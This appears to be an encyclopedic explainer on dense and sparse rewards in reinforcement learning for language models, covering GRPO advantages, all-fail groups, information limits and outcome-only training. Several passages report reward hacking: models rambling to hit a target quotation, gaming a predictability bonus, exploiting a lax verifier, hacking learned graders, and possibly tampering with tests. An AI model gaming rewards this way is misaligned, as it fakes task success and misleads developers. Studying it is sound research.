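# Dense and sparse rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

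## How rewards train a language model, and what makes them sparse or dense

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a huge body of documents. The model answers a question or works through a task, a program or a person gives the result a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model accordingly. A reward is dense if it often distinguishes one attempt or step from another, and sparse if it rarely does. Much current research on training models for mathematics, programming and tool use concerns how to make rewards denser and whether doing so is worth the effort.

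### From a reward to an update

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next one from those probabilities. Researchers call this rule for choosing the next token the policy. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. It may be a ten-line solution to an equation or a long session of reading files, editing code and running commands. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note that a conversation of several turns can involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 moves in the famous earlier successes of reinforcement learning in board and video games.

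In the simplest setup, a rollout gets a single reward when it ends, called an outcome reward. A verifier, a program that checks whether a result is correct, compares the final answer with an answer key and returns 1 or 0. The training software then uses that number to update the model's parameters.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the standard way of doing so. The quantity to raise is the average reward J. It is a sum over every possible answer, each contributing its probability times its reward. Changing the parameters θ changes only the probabilities, so the gradient of J (the direction that raises it fastest) is the sum of each reward times the gradient of a probability. Nobody can add up that sum, because there are far too many possible answers. But the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log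 p, and this identity turns the sum into an average over answers drawn from the policy, which sampling can estimate:

∇J(θ) = E( R · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, π is the policy, R is the reward and E is the average over rollouts. In a policy-gradient update, the software samples some rollouts, computes for each token the parameter change that would make that token more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and takes a small step in the combined direction. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the scoring program doesn't have to be differentiable and can be an ordinary unit test.

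Subtracting a fixed number from all the rewards leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average out to zero under the policy. But a well-chosen number makes the estimate of that update much less noisy. The natural choice is the policy's average reward. The difference between a rollout's reward and this average is its advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected. The update makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

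### GRPO and a group of eight

An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward from every partial answer. That network has to be about as large as the policy, and Shen and colleagues note that it becomes unstable when rewards are rare or all-or-nothing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced the second network with a comparison. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

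Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In the outcome-reward version, every token of rollout i gets the same advantage Aᵢ.

Suppose a policy attempts a problem eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, which is about +2.65. Each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. If the successful rollout is 900 tokens long, all 900 get +2.65, including those in any mistake the model later corrected. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that a solution that sets a problem up correctly but makes an error in the last step receives the same penalty on its correct steps as on the wrong one.

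*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for pass-or-fail rewards. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Rare successes therefore get a large advantage, while four successes in eight give +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and gives +2.47 and −0.35 for one success in eight. When all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero.

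The division by σ is contested. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards a GRPO update points from the failures towards the successes with a multiplier of exactly σ, which is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for an even split. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division, which changes the multiplier to σ², or 0.11 and 0.25 in the same two cases. Dividing therefore gives relatively more weight to groups with mostly failures or mostly successes, which tend to come from very hard and very easy problems. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a sensible way to adapt the step size to each prompt. In their experiments, it helped models with 1.5 billion parameters and made no clear difference at 7 billion.

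The division also removes the scale of the reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if seven rollouts tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets the same advantage as a single success among seven failures. This never happens with pass-or-fail rewards, but with finer scores a trivial difference can affect the model as much as an important one.

### What "dense" can mean

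Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a reward can have one without the others.

A reward can be dense in time, with scores at more points during a rollout. Shen and colleagues define reward density as the number of positions in a response that receive a training signal. *DeepSeekMath* already included a variant with this kind of reward, in which a process reward model grades each step of an answer. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized grades from that point on, so two tokens in the same rollout can have different advantages.

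A reward that arrives only once, at the end, can also be dense in the sense that it takes more values than pass and fail. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation and scored each output by its edit distance, roughly the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the target. They call this reward dense, while noting that it gives no per-token reward. For programs, *RefineRL* (2026) compares pass-or-fail with two graded scores: the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, and the square of that fraction, which makes later tests worth more. A program that passes five of ten tests before failing one gets 0 under pass-or-fail, 0.5 under the fraction and 0.25 under its square.

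Finally, a reward can be dense across groups, meaning that rollouts for the same prompt often get different scores. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai et al., 2026) measures this as active-group density, the fraction of groups in which a reward produces any nonzero advantage. If the reward is pass-or-fail and the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts is active with probability 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that probability is 99% for a problem the policy solves half the time, 66% for one it solves one time in eight, and 8% for one it solves one time in a hundred. With 32 rollouts, the last figure rises to more than a quarter. Density across groups therefore depends on the reward, the policy and the group size, and it changes during training. Zheng and colleagues tried group sizes from 4 to 32 on a tool-calling task, holding the total number of responses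 per step fixed. With larger groups, the same formatting reward was active more often, and the models learned the format sooner.

A single coding task shows how a reward can have some of these properties without the others. The model must write a program, and ten tests check it. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a staged score for such tasks: 0.2 if the code has valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The score then rises from 0.6 to 1 in proportion to the tests passed. In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, no program passes all ten tests.

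| What the program does | Rollouts | Pass-or-fail reward | Staged reward | Advantage from staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax, crashes when run | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −2.09 |
| Runs, prints nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.94 |
| Prints output, passes no test | 4 | 0 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Passes three tests | 1 | 0 | 0.72 | +0.89 |
| Passes five tests | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.34 |

The model learns nothing from this group under pass-or-fail scoring. The staged score is dense in grades and ranks the rollouts in this group. It is still sparse in time, since all of a program's tokens share one score. The four programs in the middle row pass no tests but get a positive advantage, because they scored above the group's average.

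A pass-or-fail compiler check after every edit gives a reward that is dense in time. But if the policy almost always writes code that compiles, nearly every check returns the same result, so the reward is sparse across groups.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested these properties separately. They took a model that handles shop customers' requests by calling tools and trained several copies for one update each on the same batch of rollouts. A graded final score, spread evenly over all turns, beat pass-or-fail by 0.079 on a held-out measure of task completion that averaged about 0.5 before training. Using only three grades (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the gain. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to groups in which every rollout would otherwise have failed, which suggests that the extra grades helped mainly by creating score differences within more groups.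 Moving the same credit onto the turns where the database showed progress lowered the result by 0.053, and moving it onto random turns lowered it by about as much. This is only limited evidence against concentrating credit, because the progress signal was crude and in 98% of rollouts it all landed on the one turn that wrote to the database. A more accurate way of judging steps might give better results.

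### Where rewards come from, and how they go wrong

Rewards come from three sources. The first is written rules, where a person writes a program that checks the answer, or adds bonuses for useful behaviour along the way, sometimes using potentials, which are numbers for how promising each state is. The second is learned models, which developers train on human preferences or labelled examples and use to grade whole answers or single steps. The third is the environment, the tools and systems that the language model acts on, which return compiler errors, test results or the results of a proof checker.

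All of these rewards stand in for what the developers want. In reward hacking, a policy gains reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In the film-quotation experiment, the model received the pass-or-fail reward if the quotation appeared anywhere in its output. It could get the reward by rambling until the right words turned up, so Clay and colleagues added a penalty for length.

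Each extra reward signal gives a model another way to earn reward without doing the task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports on agents that earned a small additional reward for predicting what would happen next. Training pushed them towards predictability at the expense of the task, and the small bonus had such a strong effect because GRPO divides by σ.

### What the disagreement is about

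Everyone in this debate wants a reward that is informative, easy to obtain and faithful to the goal. They disagree about which of these properties to give up when no available reward has all three.

Using only the outcome reward gives up information, but it can avoid two problems with scoring individual steps. The first is the extra computation. When Singh and colleagues scored steps by sampling fresh continuations from each one, the continuations took 91% of all the tokens generated in training. The second is faithfulness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a step grader rewards plausible-looking steps, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Outcome checks also have gaps. One of the verifiers that Singh and colleagues used accepted answers outside the required box, and the models gradually stopped using the box during training.

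Those who favour denser rewards argue that a faithful signal is of little use if it almost never varies. In a clear example from Clay and colleagues, a small model produced the target film quotation about 0.5% of the time before training. Pass-or-fail rewards raised that to 10%, and a reward based on edit distance raised it to nearly half. In the same experiment, however, edit distance did worse than pass-or-fail for a model that already produced the quotation fairly often, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as the exact words.

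It is also unsettled whether denser rewards teach a model new abilities or only help it learn faster. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward based on the share of tests passed with a pass-or-fail reward. The pass-rate reward sped up early learning but did not raise peak performance, and the two rewards led models to solve nearly the same problems. Clay and colleagues, by contrast, interpret their own results as evidence that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour the model almost never showed before. Both findings could hold if the benefit of a dense reward depends on how often the policy already succeeds without help.

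## Why a single score at the end is hard to learn from

A policy that almost never succeeds learns very little from a pass or fail at the end of each rollout, because GRPO usually has no successes to compare with the failures. It can learn much more if it succeeds about half the time. Even when some rollouts succeed, though, the final score doesn't show which steps led to success. A pass or fail also gives at most one bit of information about a rollout that may be thousands of tokens long.

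### Waiting for a first success

If a policy solves a problem with probability p, and its G rollouts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. With p = 1% and G = 8, that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. When they all fail, every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. Many developers apply a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that when every rollout fails, this penalty is the only thing still acting on the policy.

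Larger groups help, but a group of 64 takes eight times as much compute as a group of eight. At a success rate of 1%, more than half of groups of 64 still contain no success.

| Success rate | Chance that all 8 fail | Chance that all 64 fail | Rollouts needed for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 693 |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 69 |
| 5% | 66% | 4% | 14 |
| 12.5% | 34% | under 0.1% | 6 |

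Small groups also weaken the average update on hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a 5% success rate, a group of eight rollouts produces on average 54% of the update that a very large group would. A group needs 69 rollouts to reach 95% of that update, compared with 11 for a problem that the policy solves half the time.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives a real example of a group in which all eight rollouts failed, from a model that solves problems with a code interpreter. Four rollouts used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code. A fifth ran out of tokens after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, and settled on an algorithm with a basic design error. A teacher could say something useful about each failure, but GRPO gives all eight rollouts an advantage of zero.

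Unanimous groups, in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Sampling groups from the recorded attempts gave nearly the same figure. In a GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found unanimous groups in 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late, as one would expect if the model came to solve more of the problems every time. These counts include all-right groups, so they overstate how often a policy is stuck, although an all-right group wastes as much computation as an all-wrong one.

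*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a worse case. Before reinforcement learning, its model had spent too long on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Its success rate fell to 2% during reinforcement learning. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight would be unanimous according to the formula, which assumes that every problem is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the true share is higher. For example, a policy that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the others also averages 2%, but all its groups are unanimous.

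*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for problems that the policy almost never solves. A model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts. But repeated failure doesn't prove that the policy can't solve a problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calculates what success rate a string of failures can rule out. After 256 failures in a row, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.2%.

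It is less clear how much all-fail groups hold training back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints with a larger share of all-fail problems performed worse, but a weaker model would fail more problems anyway. A policy can also learn to solve problems it has always failed if training on other problems improves a skill that the hard ones need. Developers can speed this up by starting rollouts partway through a known solution, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* does, or by choosing problems that the policy solves about half the time.

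### Blame for good steps

Once a group contains both successes and failures, GRPO can separate good rollouts from bad ones. But all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the update penalizes the good steps in a failed rollout along with the mistakes.

The harm this does depends on how often a step recurs. Take the group of eight with one success, where the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Suppose four of the rollouts, including the success, begin with the same useful step. Their advantages add up to 2.65 − 3 × 0.38, or about +1.5, while those of the other four add up to −1.5. GRPO penalizes the useful step in three of the four rollouts, but on balance the step becomes more likely. If the one success had come by luck from the other four, the signs would be reversed. Over many groups, steps that raise the chance of success tend to become more likely.

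GRPO penalizes useful steps when they occur in failed rollouts. This mostly adds noise to its estimates, because successful rollouts that share a useful step give it credit. *TAPO* (2026), which concerns agents that search with tools, treats the penalty as a bias, which is a fair description of a single failed rollout but not of all the rollouts that share the step.

Noise can still be a serious problem, and it gets worse with length. In a rollout of several hundred steps, any step might have changed the result, and few of those steps recur in the same form in another rollout. *InT* (2026) looked for the first mistake in failed solutions and found that more than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th step. So in most of these failures, the penalty falls on at least 50 steps without a mistake. *InT* also cites earlier work in which failed attempts ran 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than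 successful ones.

*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for search agents. The method reduces the penalty on a step in a failed rollout if that step found a document that a successful rollout for the same question also retrieved, on the assumption that such documents are probably useful. It can't help when every rollout in a group fails, because there is no successful one to compare with. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still describes spreading one outcome score over the whole rollout as the main method for tasks with many steps, and lists credit for individual turns as an open problem.

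### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit if the policy succeeds half the time, and less otherwise. The average, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits of information and a failure about 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits per rollout. In supervised learning, by contrast, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 1% receives 6.6 bits every time, because it is always shown the answer.

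The information a model gets from a given amount of computation is the number of samples multiplied by the bits in each sample. Long rollouts reduce the number of samples, and a low success rate reduces the bits in each one. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, as a power law would imply, then going from one success in 100,000 to one in 1,000 takes twice as much as going from one in 100 to one in ten. For most of the computation needed to get from one in 100,000 to one in ten, a pass-or-fail reward carries almost no information.

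In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the effect of long rollouts. A model can gain at most roughly 16 bits per token in pretraining, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Ord puts the gain at about 3 bits once pretraining is well under way, because the next token is by then fairly predictable. As a rough check, he takes GPT-4 to have about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and about 10¹³ training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

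Ord assumes that reinforcement learning rollouts are more than 10,000 tokens long, based on the reasoning models of the time. A pass or fail grade then provides less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens, at least 30,000 times less per token than pretraining. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, it provides over a million times less per token.

Ord cautions that these numbers are upper limits, and that a model may not absorb all the information available in either kind of training. Graded scores could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, though perhaps by only a few useful bits. Ord also notes that some bits are worth more than others, since knowing whether a solution worked is more valuable than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Ord still expects such a large gap to matter, and guesses that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the tasks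 it covers but less of the breadth that came with pretraining.

Some evidence for the low bit count comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter, whose size depends on its rank. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the model received at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million bits over its entire reinforcement learning run. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, small adapters fell behind full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

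Thinking Machines Lab had expected this result from the information argument, which is some evidence for the argument. But a small adapter might also be enough because the frozen weights already contain most of the skill.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Training only 13 parameters with GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 trained parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

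### Whether so few bits are enough

If rewards carry so little information, it is puzzling that a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it reliably. One explanation is that although a reward provides very little information, all of it concerns the task. Pretraining provides far more, but most of that is about how to predict text and has no bearing on whether the model can complete a particular task. If pretraining has already brought the model close to the right behaviour, a small number of bits about the task may be enough to teach it the rest.

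Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about signal and noise. Rollouts vary in many ways, most of them irrelevant. The features that help a rollout succeed are correlated with the reward, so their effects on the update accumulate over repeated samples while the effects of uncorrelated features cancel out. In supervised fine-tuning, nothing marks which features of a worked example are essential and which are accidental, so the model has to learn both.

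This reply would explain why reinforcement learning helps a well-pretrained model so much but would do little for an untrained one. It would also explain why developers often add training on task-like text before reinforcement learning, and why the gains tend to concentrate on the rewarded tasks.

The reply is still a hypothesis, as Morris and colleagues call their own version, and they tested only mathematics. Their best results came from Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model may already have the knowledge it needs and only have to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. That is compatible with the reply, but it would limit how far the reply extends to tasks that require new knowledge. The reply also assumes that the reward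 measures the right thing, and it doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because there is no difference in reward for repeated sampling to amplify.

### What the theorems prove

Mathematicians have studied, in a more general setting, how many more rollouts an algorithm needs if it sees only the outcome and not a reward for each step. The answers range from not many more to exponentially more. Below, H is the horizon, the number of steps in a rollout, and ε is how far the learned policy may fall short of the best one.

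Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied offline learning, in which an algorithm works from a fixed set of recorded rollouts. Every step has a true reward, but the records show only the total. Their method looks for a reward function whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards, and then runs an ordinary algorithm that requires them. With n rollouts, the filled-in rewards misjudge a policy's average total by at most about

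H^(3/2) · √(C · log N / n)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often a policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded rollouts do. The extra cost of seeing only totals is thus polynomial in H, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of H and not like 2ᴴ.

The result is surprising because errors at different steps could cancel. If the fitted function overrates one step and underrates a later one by the same amount, the total is still correct. The proof depends on rollouts that pass through the same state. When many rollouts reach and leave a state by different routes, errors that cancel along one combination of routes show up in the total along another.

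This works only if the total is the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function is among the candidates, and the records cover what the policies being considered would do.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how many more rollouts this takes in a similar setting. For a task of H steps, learning from total rewards takes on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts, compared with H³/ε² when step rewards are visible. The extra factor of H means that a 100-step task needs roughly 100 times as many rollouts. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this factor, even if each step offers only two actions and their effects are fully predictable.

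Ren and Xie also prove that an offline algorithm may need far more rollouts, on the order of 2ᴴ, when a rollout passes only if every step is right. A combination lock with 20 two-way switches shows why. If someone marks each switch right or wrong, a single attempt reveals the whole code. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, each failure rules out just one of about a million combinations. This is the all-fail problem again, because a random attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰.

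Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method for online learning, in which the algorithm chooses what to try next. The number of samples it needs is polynomial if the task has low coverability, which means that one fixed mixture of states and actions can represent everything the candidate policies might do. A comparable method that sees step rewards needs fewer samples by at most about a factor of H, the number of steps. Fitting the step rewards first and then relying on them works offline but can fail online. In one small example, two candidate reward functions agree on every total reward the algorithm sees, and if it relies on the wrong one, it never tries the action that would tell them apart. The online method therefore fits rewards and long-term values together.

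Chen and colleagues then constructed a two-step task in which outcome feedback is exponentially worse than feedback on each step. An agent has to find a hidden direction in a space of d dimensions. The reward for the first step rises as the agent's guess gets closer to the hidden direction, and the reward for the second step falls by the same amount. An agent that sees both rewards can tell whether its guesses are getting closer, and needs on the order of d²/ε² attempts. These changes cancel in the total, so every wrong guess gets an average total of 2/3 and the right one gets slightly more. An agent that sees only the total has to try the directions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with d.

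These results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions. In the hidden-direction task, no single mixture of guesses can cover exponentially many directions well, so coverability is poor and the favourable theorem guarantees little. In the lock, random attempts cover both positions of every switch, but the outcome isn't a sum of rewards for the separate switches. Giving zero reward for every step except the last would make it a sum, but the final state would then have to record all 20 settings, and good coverage would require trying every combination.

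Language models are close to that last case. The state of a language model is all the text so far, so two rollouts for the same prompt share a state only until they first differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of direct preference optimization, a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. They write that, at the level of tokens, covering states and actions essentially amounts to covering whole rollouts, which can be exponentially harder. They suggest that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from limitations of current algorithms and not from a basic statistical difficulty. Their conclusion is better supported for a robot that can reach the same position by many paths than for a model that writes text.

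The theorems also leave out much of what matters in training. They compare outcome rewards with true step rewards, but a real project gets its step rewards from a rule, a model or a tool that may be wrong. Their algorithms search over whole families of reward and value functions, which GRPO does not do. They also describe worst cases, without the better starting point that pretraining provides. A policy that already sets each of the 20 switches correctly 95% of the time, independently, opens the lock in 36% of its attempts, and 97% of its groups of eight attempts contain at least one success.

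## The case for keeping the outcome reward alone

Some developers keep the outcome reward alone. A verifier that checks only the final answer needs no labels for intermediate steps. It gives the same reward for any route to the right answer, so the policy can find methods that nobody thought to reward. It is also harder to fool than a learned grader because persuasive working can't make a wrong answer pass, although an agent that can reach the tests may tamper with them. These developers attribute sparse rewards to poorly chosen tasks and too few attempts, so they favor choosing better tasks and sampling more attempts over changing the reward.

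### DeepSeek-R1's reward

The best-known example is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part checked the final answer against a key, or ran code against test cases. The format part checked that the reasoning was between the required tags. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own work, although neither part of the reward measured that. Pretraining had probably prepared the model well, since DeepSeek notes that the data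 included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI models.

DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning, because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes computation. It gave three reasons for dropping process reward models, which grade each step. The first was that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. The second was that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. The third was that a learned step grader inevitably leads to reward hacking. DeepSeek still found such graders useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and said its failures didn't show that the approach was unworkable. It concluded that the gains didn't justify the extra computation in its own experiments. A grader that was more accurate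 or needed less computation could change that result.

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This made the output easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks. For helpfulness and safety, DeepSeek used learned reward models rather than rules. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes using rules wherever a rule could check the answer and learned models elsewhere. The argument for outcome rewards alone is therefore strongest for tasks with checkable answers.

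*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, found that researchers had come to favour rule-based outcome rewards. Some dropped even the format reward, since a well-prompted model could learn the format from accuracy rewards alone. In *VTool-R1* (2025), researchers training models to use visual tools while answering questions about charts and tables tried rewarding the process as well. Penalizing incorrect tool calls often made the models stop using tools, and rewarding successful calls led to ones that looked right but contributed nothing to the answer. The researchers went back to rewarding only correct answers, using a small language model to compare each answer with the reference.

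### Choosing tasks and attempts

A curriculum starts with easier tasks and moves to harder ones as the policy improves, which produces more mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures. If practice on easy problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight that are mixed rises from 8% to 57%. Developers can also pick prompts they expect the policy to solve about half the time, which gave Singh and colleagues a small gain at equal compute. Training on similar data before reinforcement learning also raises the starting success rate. For agents, *State2State* (2026) derives such data from the environment where the agent will later act.

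Dynamic sampling works on the batch instead. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made the method popular. It runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 rollouts for each.
2. Check every final answer, scoring 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. Discard each prompt whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and put the others in a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, return to the first step with new prompts and the same policy.
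5. Once it is full, compute the advantages within each group and update the policy.

Dynamic sampling discards unanimous groups, so it requires extra generation. If 44% of groups of eight are unanimous, as Bay and Yearick calculated for one large set of problems, filling a batch with 100 mixed groups takes about 179 groups. That is roughly 1,430 rollouts, of which 630 are discarded. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because in many systems the time per step depends mainly on the few longest rollouts. The paper added its techniques to GRPO one at a time, and dynamic sampling produced the largest gain, raising the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, though it was added last, on top of the other changes.

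*What Broke & Why* recommends dynamic sampling as the one idea to take from *DAPO* for mathematics. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling increased the compute needed for each step and held accuracy back after about 75 steps. Its explanation is that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the wrong ones. But *DAPO* removes whole groups of answers, so the experiment may have tested a different procedure.

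*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a more serious objection. Because every prompt gets the same number of rollouts, all the rollouts for a hard prompt usually fail, and the prompt drops out of training. Training then concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, and those at the edge of the model's ability rarely contribute. The paper proposes adapting the number of rollouts to the prompt, so that the model has more chances to solve hard ones.

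*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for larger groups. Pu and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, where a model writes and runs Python over dozens of turns to operate simulated everyday apps, and hidden tests check the result. Earlier researchers had used groups of at most eight, found that the hardest tasks harmed training, and dropped them or turned to denser rewards. Pu and colleagues attribute this harm to the small groups. In their account, a hard task usually gave no signal, and when one rollout in eight succeeded, that lucky attempt received a large advantage and dominated the group's update.

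Their remedy is to measure first. A pilot run estimates the success rate p on the hardest tasks, and the developer chooses τ, the share of groups that should be mixed. The group size n then has to satisfy roughly

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

For a success rate of 5% and a target of 80%, this gives 32 rollouts. At 1% it gives 161.

The full method, CANOPY, keeps the hardest tasks and rewards only rollouts that pass every test. Pu and colleagues reject the fraction of tests passed as a reward because it can reward progress along a wrong approach. They also keep a KL penalty, which *DAPO* drops. An environment like AppWorld has few tasks, so training has to revisit them many times, and without the penalty the policy's attempts may become too alike to produce groups with both successes and failures. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way completed 86.9% of tasks in AppWorld's standard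 test and 67.6% in its harder one. It topped the public leaderboard in February 2026 and scored more than 50 points above the untrained model. The same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. The AppWorld scores also reflect a larger allowance of turns at test time, so larger groups don't account for all of the improvement.

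Outcome rewards alone may work less well on longer tasks. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Outcome-only GRPO raised its average score from 0.284 to 0.413, but on the longest type of task, which averaged more than 60 turns, it raised the score only from 0.152 to 0.201. Adding step rewards early in training and then phasing them out raised that score to 0.293. On the three shorter types, the same addition improved on outcome-only training by at most about 10%. The final score for the longest task came entirely from a language model acting as judge, so this result doesn't test training on checked answers. The score was also graded, which makes exact ties within a group less likely. A more plausible explanation for the small gain is that GRPO could not identify which of the 60 or so turns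 had mattered.

### The process reward already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that GRPO already does some of this sorting. Take again the group of eight with one success, in which four rollouts, including the success, begin with the same step. Suppose that the step is identical word for word. Its tokens then follow the same text in all four rollouts, so the parameter change that would make them more likely is the same each time, and only the sum of the four advantages matters. That sum is about +1.5. Training would make exactly the same update if each of the four rollouts received, for that step alone, an advantage based on their average reward of 1/4:

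(0.25 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +0.38

The average reward of the rollouts that share an opening estimates how often that opening leads to success, which is what a process reward model is meant to predict. Sullivan and Koller prove that this holds for every shared opening in a group, so GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to GRPO with a particular process reward.

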